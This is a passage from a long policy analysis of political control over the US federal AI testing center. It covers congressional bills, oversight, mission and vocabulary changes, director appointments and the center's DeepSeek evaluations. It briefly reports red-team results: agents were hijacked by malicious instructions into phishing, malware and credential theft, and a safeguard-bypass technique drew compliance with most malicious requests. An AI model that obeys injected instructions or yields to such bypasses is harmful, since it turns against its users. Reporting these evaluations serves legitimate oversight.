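Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish a model evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who wanted to keep publishing could argue that Congress gave this decision to the director, not the Secretary. The argument is reasonable but would probably not help for long, because the power to appoint an official generally includes the power to dismiss them unless Congress limits it. The Secretary could therefore install a new director who decided against publication, though civil service rules might slow this down if the current director was a career official. The center would still have to publish its standards and guidelines, and the Secretary would still have to report yearly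 to two committees of Congress on the center's budget, its goals and any new AI capabilities that bear on national security. That report would not have to include the result of any particular test.

The Great American AI Act would have made the order easier to defend, because it has no rule on publishing the center's own model tests. It requires periodic summaries of the private auditors' findings but sets no deadline for them, and in June 2026 a newly created auditing system would have had little to summarize. Under this draft, too, the Secretary could have replaced the director. But this draft differs in having the director write the yearly report to Congress, which includes an assessment of dangerous new capabilities. A director who could not publish a finding could still put its substance in that report, if they were still in office when it was due.

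The FRONTIER Act does not cover the center, so the Secretary could still have stopped the center's reports. The Secretary could also have dismissed the Under Secretary. Some information would still have reached the public, because the bill puts most of the duty to publish on companies. A developer must post a report on each new frontier model, including the results of its own catastrophic risk assessments. The largest developers must also publish their auditors' reports, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them. State attorneys general who opt in can request a review of a redaction that seems too broad, but the Under Secretary conducts the review. The Secretary could not stop these disclosures by silencing government staff, but the findings would come from developers and the auditors they pay.

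In all three cases, the Secretary could have stopped the center's test reports and replaced an official who objected. Congress could write a stronger rule without much difficulty by basing it on one in the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, the Secretary must publish any final emergency order, may remove details only for listed reasons such as trade secrets or national security, and must explain what they removed and why. If the same rule applied to model tests, officials could still withhold a working method of attack, but they would have to give a reason for withholding a whole report.

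Both texts that codify the center also include a confidentiality rule under which it could not publish information that a company had shared with it unless the company agreed. Read narrowly, the rule covers documents and technical material that the company hands over. It could also be read to cover what the center learns by testing a model to which the company gave it access, which would let the company veto an embarrassing report. An official who wanted to withhold the report would only have to adopt this broader reading.

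### Arguments for and against the bills

The Great American AI Act would codify existing federal programs and override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Supporters think a single national standard and a properly funded federal center justify a pause in state regulation. Most of the recorded criticism is about the states' role. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed the draft, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the effort but wanted states to keep the lead. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's view that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These critics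 were not mainly concerned with who controls the center, but the case for pausing state regulation depends on it. If a Secretary silences the center during the pause, the public loses both state and federal scrutiny of AI.

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* presented the bill as support for the cybersecurity goals in the president's AI Action Plan. The strongest criticism came from the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, who called the $20 million authorization "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the limit on technical experts, but withdrew both amendments, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Babin also favored more money but, Roll Call reported, did not want to authorize the center in a way that would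 "undermine future progress on the bill".

Other amendments from members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own. These are ordinary forms of political direction. None of the amendments the House Science Committee recorded for this bill dealt with publishing test results or with appointing and removing the director. The center would stop publishing research within months, but in June members apparently did not see its independence as a problem they needed to solve.

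Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Franklin argued that it would regulate only a handful of companies, and Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought a committee vote in September and new language in the bill on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

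The bill's weak point is the office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules for developers' safety plans and for the licensing of auditors, with no authorized budget and no special power to hire experts. The office would therefore depend heavily on whatever staff and money the Secretary chose to lend it. An official could also misuse the office's powers. For example, the office could order an extra audit of one of the largest developers at any time to validate earlier findings or monitor a change in risk. This is a sensible safety measure, but a politically motivated official could use it against a disfavored company.

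Congress could pass both the AI Security and Innovation Act and the FRONTIER Act, since they cover different subjects. They may even be two parts of one plan, because the Great American AI Act would have the center report to the House Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act would send its reports to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Commerce Department would then have one office that tests models but cannot regulate and another that regulates but has no testers of its own. The two might not work together well, because the AI Security and Innovation Act would bar any government from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. Read literally, this could prevent the Secretary from basing an emergency order on evidence the company had given the center.

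### Progress in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further than the other two bills, having left committee in June. Committee approval does not guarantee a vote in the House, however, because the majority party's leaders control the floor. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text, but it must go through the whole process again.

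The main Senate bill has been the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced with others in April 2024 to codify what was then the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A 2026 bill, S. 3952, follows the same outline, with the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation in place of the institute. H.R. 8516 also begins with a section on the center. All of these texts predate the name change to CAISSI. If Congress enacted the House Science Committee's version, the center would get its fourth name.

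Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to the yearly defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The National AI Initiative Act, which the AI Security and Innovation Act would amend, became law as part of the defense bill for fiscal 2021. The December 8 text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes several other bills, such as a water resources act and a forestry act. None of its nine divisions is named after a bill on the center, although a shorter provision could fit in the last one, "Other Matters".

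Leaders of a few committees settle the final text of the defense bill in private, and members then vote on thousands of pages at once. The leaders could therefore add or remove a clause on publication or the director's tenure without any public debate, which is a drawback of this route for an agency whose independence is in question.

### Oversight as a means of pressure

Congressional committees can influence an agency long before a bill passes. They can ask for a briefing, hold a hearing, request documents or, if the majority agrees, issue a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. An agency that needs a committee's help with its budget or founding law has good reason to answer the committee's letters, even though they are not legally binding.

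In December 2023, within weeks of the AI Safety Institute's creation, members of Congress from both parties wrote to the director of NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They included Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat. Press reports identified the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, as a likely recipient of the funding. The members complained that NIST had not announced a competition or explained how it would judge applicants. They also criticized AI safety research, saying that groups in the field too often cited one another and did not expose their work to outside experts. They asked NIST to hold the institute's grantees to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

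The letter was probably not interference by the definitions that federal science agencies use. Members of both parties signed it, and open competition and expert review are scientific reasons for questioning a grant. It could still influence what the institute studied. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early research on catastrophic AI risk, and critics of that research welcomed the committee's doubts. A new institute that wanted to avoid a second letter might choose grantees further from that community, or give fewer grants. NIST said at the time that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions, so it is hard to know how much the letter changed.

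Republican objections in 2024 were more openly political. In July, the party's platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which had given the institute its original mandate, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Later that month, the Senate Commerce Committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, added language directing the president to stop agencies from requiring AI systems to meet certain equity standards. In November, while the institute was hosting its foreign counterparts in San Francisco, Cruz asked the attorney general to look into whether a British research organization had tried to influence American AI policy without registering as a foreign agent.

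In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to establish the institute in law before the year ended. Congress did not, and the institute entered President Trump's second term with no law protecting its name or mission. The Republican objections may have contributed, but most bills fail for lack of time, and this one had Republican sponsors in both chambers.

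The House Science Committee has gone much further with another agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2015 scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a paper in *Science* concluding that global warming had not slowed since 1998, as some earlier data had suggested. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who then chaired the committee, doubted the result and in October subpoenaed the agency's internal communications about the study. NOAA had already shared its data and briefed the committee's staff, but it refused to hand over the scientists' emails. Smith replied that whistleblowers had described the study as rushed. Scientific societies protested, Smith narrowed the demand, and NOAA eventually turned over some messages from other officials. In 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that NOAA's corrected ocean temperatures agreed well with independent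 readings from buoys, floats and satellites.

The subpoena did not change the paper. It is more likely to have affected later work, because scientists who expect a committee to read their emails may write to each other less frankly or choose less contentious subjects. The AI center would be easier to intimidate than NOAA, which had thousands of employees, a wide range of duties and supporters in every coastal state. A demand for several years of emails could occupy much of the center's small staff for weeks. The center also has more to lose, because Congress has not yet given it a legal foundation.

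Committee leaders can limit what an agency studies even more easily by deciding which amendments members may offer. For the June 2026 session, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to help NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She did not offer it, and told the committee that the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she did. Babin answered that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would take up every idea, Roll Call reported. The dispute concerned a different bill and a different part of NIST, but the same committee leaders would have handled any proposal to make the center publish its tests.

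The same tools can also help an agency. When staff are afraid to report interference, as some told GAO they were, a committee may be the only outside body able to find out about it. Senator Ted Budd used oversight to press for more information when he wrote a letter asking about the halt in the center's test reports. Minority members can also write letters, but they usually cannot issue subpoenas, so an administration whose party controls the committees can often leave their questions unanswered.

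## Changing the mission and the vocabulary

The Commerce Secretary and the White House can redirect the center by choosing which risks its staff study, whose models they report on and what words they use. This doesn't require passing a law, cutting the center's budget or changing test results. The Trump administration has changed all three since early 2025, mostly in public documents.

### The founding aims and the June 2025 statement

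The Biden administration published the center's aims in May 2024. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) lists the first two goals as advancing the science of AI safety and spreading good safety practices. The third was to support coordination on AI safety, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced plans for a global network of safety institutes at the same time. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* adds the practical tasks of testing advanced models for new risks, writing guidelines and doing technical research. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), names risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

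Secretary Lutnick replaced these aims in June 2025. In the Department of Commerce statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

| Duty | Founding aims, 2023–24 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Public safety and individual rights dropped |
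| Testing models | Find and evaluate new risks in advanced models | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security | Kept, but narrower |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary; joint work on testing and on reducing risks | Voluntary; testing and joint research | Kept |
| Guidelines | Assessing and reducing risks | Measuring and improving security; helping industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with security in place of safety |
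| Foreign AI systems | Not a stated goal | Compare them with American systems, track their adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard American firms against "burdensome" foreign rules; ensure US dominance of AI standards | Replaced |

The center kept more of its daily work than its new name suggests. Under the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Lutnick's list does not include this task, but it does not forbid it either, and the words "such as" allow for risks that the list does not name. Still, a manager with a small budget will probably fund the listed tasks first.

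The duties abroad changed most. Experts from many countries usually settle international technical standards by consensus, and an American delegate whose stated job is to ensure American dominance may find it harder to persuade them. Some practical cooperation has survived. The updates NIST lists under the center's new name, adopted in June 2025, include joint work with its British counterpart.

### New terms for research partners

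The vocabulary had begun to change three months before the mission did. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent a new agreement to the center's outside research partners, who belonged to a consortium that NIST had launched in 2024 with about 200 members. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a republished copy of the WIRED story, the agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also left out earlier work on tracing where digital content comes from and labeling content made by AI.

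None of this forbade partners from studying fairness, but a list of expected skills influences who applies and whom members send. A university that would have offered a specialist in discriminatory lending software might send someone else, or not join. The center would then learn less about such harm, even though nobody had suppressed a finding.

*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) objected to treating bias as a political matter and traced the language to an executive order that Trump had signed in January. Researchers can measure some kinds of bias quite directly, for example by giving a model many pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing its answers. They can look for political slant similarly, by asking a model to defend each party's tax policy and comparing the results. The request to reduce ideological bias is therefore not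 unscientific in itself, but there is a danger that officials will decide beforehand which answers count as neutral. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) said the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities could affect the study of powerful AI systems at NIST.

The CDC had a similar dispute in December 2017. The *Washington Post* reported that officials had told staff to avoid seven words and phrases in budget documents, including "diversity", "transgender" and "science-based". The agency's director denied that it had any banned words, and some officials described the list as advice on getting a budget through a Republican Congress. The list applied to budget requests, but NIST's new terms went further into the science because they described the expertise NIST wanted from researchers.

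### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 for organizations that build or use AI. It also called for the center to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

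According to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the plan's other tasks for the center were mostly conventional security work, which could include testing for malign foreign influence. Curl, who sorted the plan's tasks by agency, also lists guidelines to help other agencies run their own evaluations and, under the Commerce Department, possible guidelines on detecting deepfakes. The deepfake item brought back part of a subject that NIST had removed in March from its partners' agreement.

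On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI models with "ideological agendas". Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order's definition of partisan bias included diversity, equity and inclusion as well as critical race theory. The center has since agreed to support AI evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. If those evaluations tested for ideological bias, the center's scores could affect which companies win federal contracts. The choice of test questions would then be an obvious target for political pressure.

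The White House told a technical agency which subjects to remove from a risk framework the agency had already published, which is different from choosing research topics. The White House was also inconsistent about misinformation. It wanted the word removed from guidance for American organizations while the center checked Chinese models for misleading official claims.

The law limits how far NIST can take such deletions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the framework, also requires NIST to develop common definitions for aspects of trustworthy AI, including safety, fairness and bias. It doesn't mention misinformation or climate change, so references to them had less protection.

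NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice of the White House's instruction while the agency worked on a revision. NIST (2026) released the draft on December 9, more than 16 months after the plan, and the public can comment until February 8. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the first version's structure of four main functions and 72 subcategories, and organizations that already use the framework will not have to change much. The draft pays more attention to AI agents and to using risk management to gain AI's benefits. The continuity suggests that NIST protected the technical core, although it could have rewritten subcategories without changing their number.

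### From "safety" to "Super Intelligence"

In May 2026 NIST removed the word "safety" from the name of its research consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National reported that NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and AI adoption. NIST also said the change would help carry out the AI Action Plan. The consortium would continue "some of its previous work" and have six task groups on measurement and evaluation. NIST invited new members to apply. As with the 2025 agreement, the stated purpose could affect who joined, but the work was still about measurement.

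The next change of vocabulary applied to the whole executive branch. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the September 29 order that led to the center's third name, directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and official letters. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

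NIST updated its main AI page the day after the order. The page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of risk management. The draft risk framework became the SI Risk Management Framework. Other agencies made similar changes. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) now has a note citing the order. Because the order applied to every agency, the center's new name is poor evidence that anyone singled the center out.

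The new term still causes problems for NIST, whose work depends on exact definitions. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every subject. The order defines "super intelligence" broadly enough to include an ordinary spam filter. NIST already used "SI" for the International System of Units, the modern metric system, which it oversees in the United States.

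In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user. Researchers can measure it by comparing how people with and without the model do on the same difficult task. The center was still doing technical work on a standard AI safety question under the new vocabulary. But a reader who took the title literally might think the guidance applied only to systems more capable than any human.

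Compliance elsewhere has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on several departments' websites and reported that Trump had called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy". The remark could make federal scientists more careful about other politically sensitive words, though there is no evidence yet that it has changed their research.

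### Two reports on DeepSeek

The center's reports on Chinese models are a good test of what the new mission did to its work, because the White House chose the subject and the staff did the measuring. On September 30, 2025 the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

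- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
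- When testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick credited the AI Action Plan for the report. He concluded from the findings that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

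The second report was narrower in scope and drier in tone. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. The center tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics.

The center combined the scores using item response theory, a method from exam grading that assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. On the center's reporting scale, every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given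 task were about 12 times as high.

The eight-month figure depends partly on the choice of tasks. V4 Pro scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. It fell well behind on abstract reasoning, a cyber benchmark and a private software test that the center had built. Keeping a test private stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test. The center gave all five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics results together counted as much as the one in abstract reasoning.

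The center committed to its benchmarks in advance to avoid choosing tasks to suit a conclusion, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor, that V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The May report has no measure of CCP narratives and no tests of hijacking or of ways around the model's safeguards.

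### The dispute over the DeepSeek reports

Some AI developers saw the first report as an attack on a commercial rival. Eric Hartford, who makes open AI models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report was political and contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Critics could point out that the White House had chosen which country to examine and had told the center to look for Communist Party talking points, and that the Secretary then presented the findings as a national victory.

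Supporters can answer that the security results do not depend on anyone's motives. DeepSeek had published the models, so a university or company that doubted the 94 percent figure could run its own test. A business deciding whether to let an AI agent read its email needs to know how easily an attacker can take control of that agent, regardless of who asked for the test. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) cited both the V4 Pro report and the center's published research on significant security vulnerabilities.

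This reply is convincing for the hijacking and safeguard tests but less so for the measure of CCP narratives. Checking whether a foreign government's propaganda affects a model's answers has a legitimate security purpose, but the center tested only for Chinese narratives, so it could show only that Chinese models were worse in that respect. A more neutral test would also have covered false claims favored by other governments, including the American one. The four-to-one ratio also means that American models repeated some of the Chinese narratives, which Lutnick did not mention in his statement.

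Lutnick's conclusion also went beyond the evidence. The center had tested only one developer, so its results could not show that foreign AI in general was dangerous. But the same announcement included the numbers, so readers could compare them with his claim. Officials who exaggerate a published finding do less damage than those who alter it, because other people can correct the exaggeration.

The center's choice of results to publish is harder to judge. In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart released test reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its best-known reports since September 2025 have covered Chinese models, and in the summer of 2026 it assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A preference for publishing rivals' weaknesses could explain this pattern, but so could the center's access to the models. It can download DeepSeek's models and publish what it finds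 without asking anyone, whereas its work on unreleased American models depends on agreements with the companies.

Lutnick's choice of risks was political direction, and most of the change of mission appears to be too. But there are also sound security reasons to study Chinese models, and the center has kept testing, with more than forty model evaluations now completed. The cost result in the V4 Pro report suggests that staff could still publish a finding unfavorable to American companies as late as May 2026. The number of evaluations is weaker evidence of their independence, because it would be the same if officials had softened or withheld some results.

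The instruction to delete subjects from the risk framework is the hardest to defend as ordinary policy direction. An administration may decide that NIST should spend less time on misinformation, but the Action Plan gave no scientific, legal or security reason for removing the subjects, and instead called for AI systems "free from top-down ideological bias". The framework is voluntary advice, not a test result, so the deletions do not falsify any measurement, but they could leave organizations with less guidance on a risk that NIST's experts had thought worth including.

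## Choosing and removing directors

The Commerce Secretary can also redirect the center by replacing its director. Two directors left between April and July 2026. Press reports linked the first departure to the director's previous employer, and Commerce gave no reason for the second.

### The Secretary's choice

The choice of director was political from the beginning, even though the work is technical. No law established the center, so the Secretary can appoint its director without a Senate vote, and the job has no fixed term or required qualifications. In February 2024 Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped shape the executive order behind the AI Safety Institute. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, President Biden's national economic adviser, Lael Brainard, welcomed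 the prospect that Kelly would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI". Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic.

How easily the Secretary can dismiss a director depends on the type of appointment, which is unclear for the center's recent directors. Many senior federal managers belong to the Senior Executive Service. An agency may remove a noncareer member "at any time" and has to give that person only a written notice, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. Career members have more protection, but usually only after a year of probation. Until then, an agency can remove them for poor performance with one day's notice, and they cannot appeal to the board that hears federal employment disputes, according to *Chapter 8* of the guide for agencies from the federal personnel office (OPM). An official who agrees to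 resign gives up these protections.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in December 2024. Burns had helped create MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test for language models. On April 23 Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall instead.

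Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. The *Washington Post* gave the most specific reason, which appears in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, gave a similar explanation in July in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

| Account | Had Burns started? | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, as summarized by MeriTalk | Yes | Officials asked Burns to resign | The White House realized that Burns had worked for Anthropic |
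| Commerce Department and other sources, in Mitchell | No, still going through onboarding | Commerce selected Fall instead | The department decided to move in a different direction |
| AP, published by ABC News | Yes | The center hired and fired its director within days | None |
| Transformer | Yes, four days earlier | The White House stepped in to remove Burns | Partly the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic |

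Commerce's explanation is too vague to contradict the *Post*'s, because a White House objection could be why the department changed direction. The accounts differ more clearly on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell's article has a note that an earlier version described Burns as leaving the center. If Burns had not formally taken the job, Commerce was withdrawing an offer and would not have needed to follow the rules on removal.

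Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He had far more experience than Burns in running government science, but less inside knowledge of frontier models. Commerce may have preferred Fall for that experience, but it did not publicly compare the two.

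As director, Fall took part in technical meetings with Anthropic when the administration restricted exports of the company's Mythos and Fable models. The center had apparently tested the model days before it went offline. Even so, Transformer concluded that the president's advisers and several business leaders had influenced the outcome more than the center's evaluations.

Commerce confirmed on July 20 that Fall was leaving after three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no details about the circumstances. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. But the department's April statement announcing Fall as the center's "next Director" did not mention a time limit. This difference does not explain the resignation, since a planned handover, a personal decision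 or a policy dispute could each have led to the same brief announcement.

Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director of the center. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in at NIST three weeks earlier, on June 30, after the Senate confirmed him. NIST (2026) announced his appointment as its head in July. Commerce told Axios that it expected to announce a permanent director of the center "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by November 8, almost sixteen weeks later, when AP reported that Raman was doing both jobs.

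Besides the demands on Raman's time, the arrangement leaves the center's staff with one fewer senior official who might object if someone at Commerce wants to change a report. Normally, the center's director can defend the report to the head of NIST, but Raman holds both posts. Although Raman may be just as willing to defend the staff, they no longer have a director whose only job is to run the center.

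### A loyalty test or a conflict of interest

The argument that Burns's removal was a loyalty test starts with the administration's dispute with Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court. If the *Post*'s account is right, the White House objected to Burns because of that dispute and did not require evidence that Burns would misuse the job.

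The reported objection was also specific to Anthropic. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, but none of these accounts mentions a complaint about that. A general objection to people from AI companies would have applied to both employers.

But the administration was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model when Burns left. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the White House was moving by May 1 toward bringing Anthropic back into government work because its best models were too powerful to ignore. The White House could have wanted the company's technology without wanting a former Anthropic employee to evaluate it.

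There was also a reasonable argument for keeping Burns away from Anthropic's models. A director who had recently worked with the people who built a model might trust their explanations too readily. If the director still owned shares in the company, a damaging report could cost them money. A director might instead judge a former employer too harshly in order to look independent. Even if a test was fair, OpenAI or Google could blame the director's past for a result that favored Anthropic.

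Federal agencies normally handle conflicts of interest through recusal, meaning the official stays out of certain decisions. A criminal law forbids federal employees from working on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests, including stock they or their spouses own. A director with Anthropic shares would usually have to sell them, get a waiver or leave testing of the company's models to someone else.

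A separate ethics rule generally covers an official's former employers for one year, even if the official has sold any shares. During that year, the official should not handle a matter to which the former employer is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality, unless the agency permits it because its need for the official outweighs that concern. Burns would probably have needed such permission to oversee an evaluation of an Anthropic model. The year had presumably run out for OpenAI, since Burns had moved to Anthropic 16 months earlier. The rule would not have prevented Burns from writing testing guidelines for the whole industry.

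Recusal would have been awkward at the center because it tests so few companies. Mythos Preview was one of the most important models of the spring, and Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities. A director who could not work on it would have missed some of the center's most urgent work. Recusal could also have affected evaluations of other companies. The center's first report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used an Anthropic model as one of its American reference points, so a recused director might have had to stay out of parts of that evaluation.

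These difficulties could justify choosing someone else, but they were foreseeable when Commerce picked Burns. His LinkedIn profile listed his employment at Anthropic. If officials had discovered a conflict that recusal could not solve, they could have said so without criticizing Burns. None of the accounts mentions anyone considering and rejecting recusal. The loyalty explanation therefore fits the reported facts better, although it depends heavily on the *Post*'s account of the White House's objections.

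Even if the removal was based on a loyalty test, it might not have been political interference. A former employer's dispute with the Pentagon is not a scientific reason to reject someone, but under the federal task force's rule on staffing, the decision must also be intended to affect policy. The reports do not show that the White House was trying to change the center's findings.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

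An appointment to the center also caused a dispute under the Biden administration. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could become dangerous.

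VentureBeat's anonymous sources objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations' welfare. Many people in these movements worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. The employees feared that Christiano's views would compromise NIST's objectivity. One source also complained that Raimondo had rushed his hiring.

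Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety anyway, in the Department of Commerce's April 16 announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The threatened resignations do not appear to have followed. Christiano's supporters could reply that an institute set up to test dangerous AI needed someone who had thought hard about the danger, and that beliefs about a risk are different from a financial interest in the result.

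Christiano had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He resigned from the trust to join the institute. This was a conventional way to deal with a conflict of interest, because it ended the relationship and let the government hire him.

In July 2026 Transformer still described Christiano as the center's head of AI safety, so the Trump administration had not excluded everyone with past ties to Anthropic. This is evidence against the broadest version of the loyalty explanation. But his case was not equivalent to Burns's, because he had a less prominent job and had left the trust before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

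In the 2024 dispute, NIST employees could complain to a journalist or threaten to leave, but the Secretary could still hire Christiano over their objections. Two years later, if the *Post* is right, an objection from the White House was enough to stop an appointment that Commerce had already made.

### The firing at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

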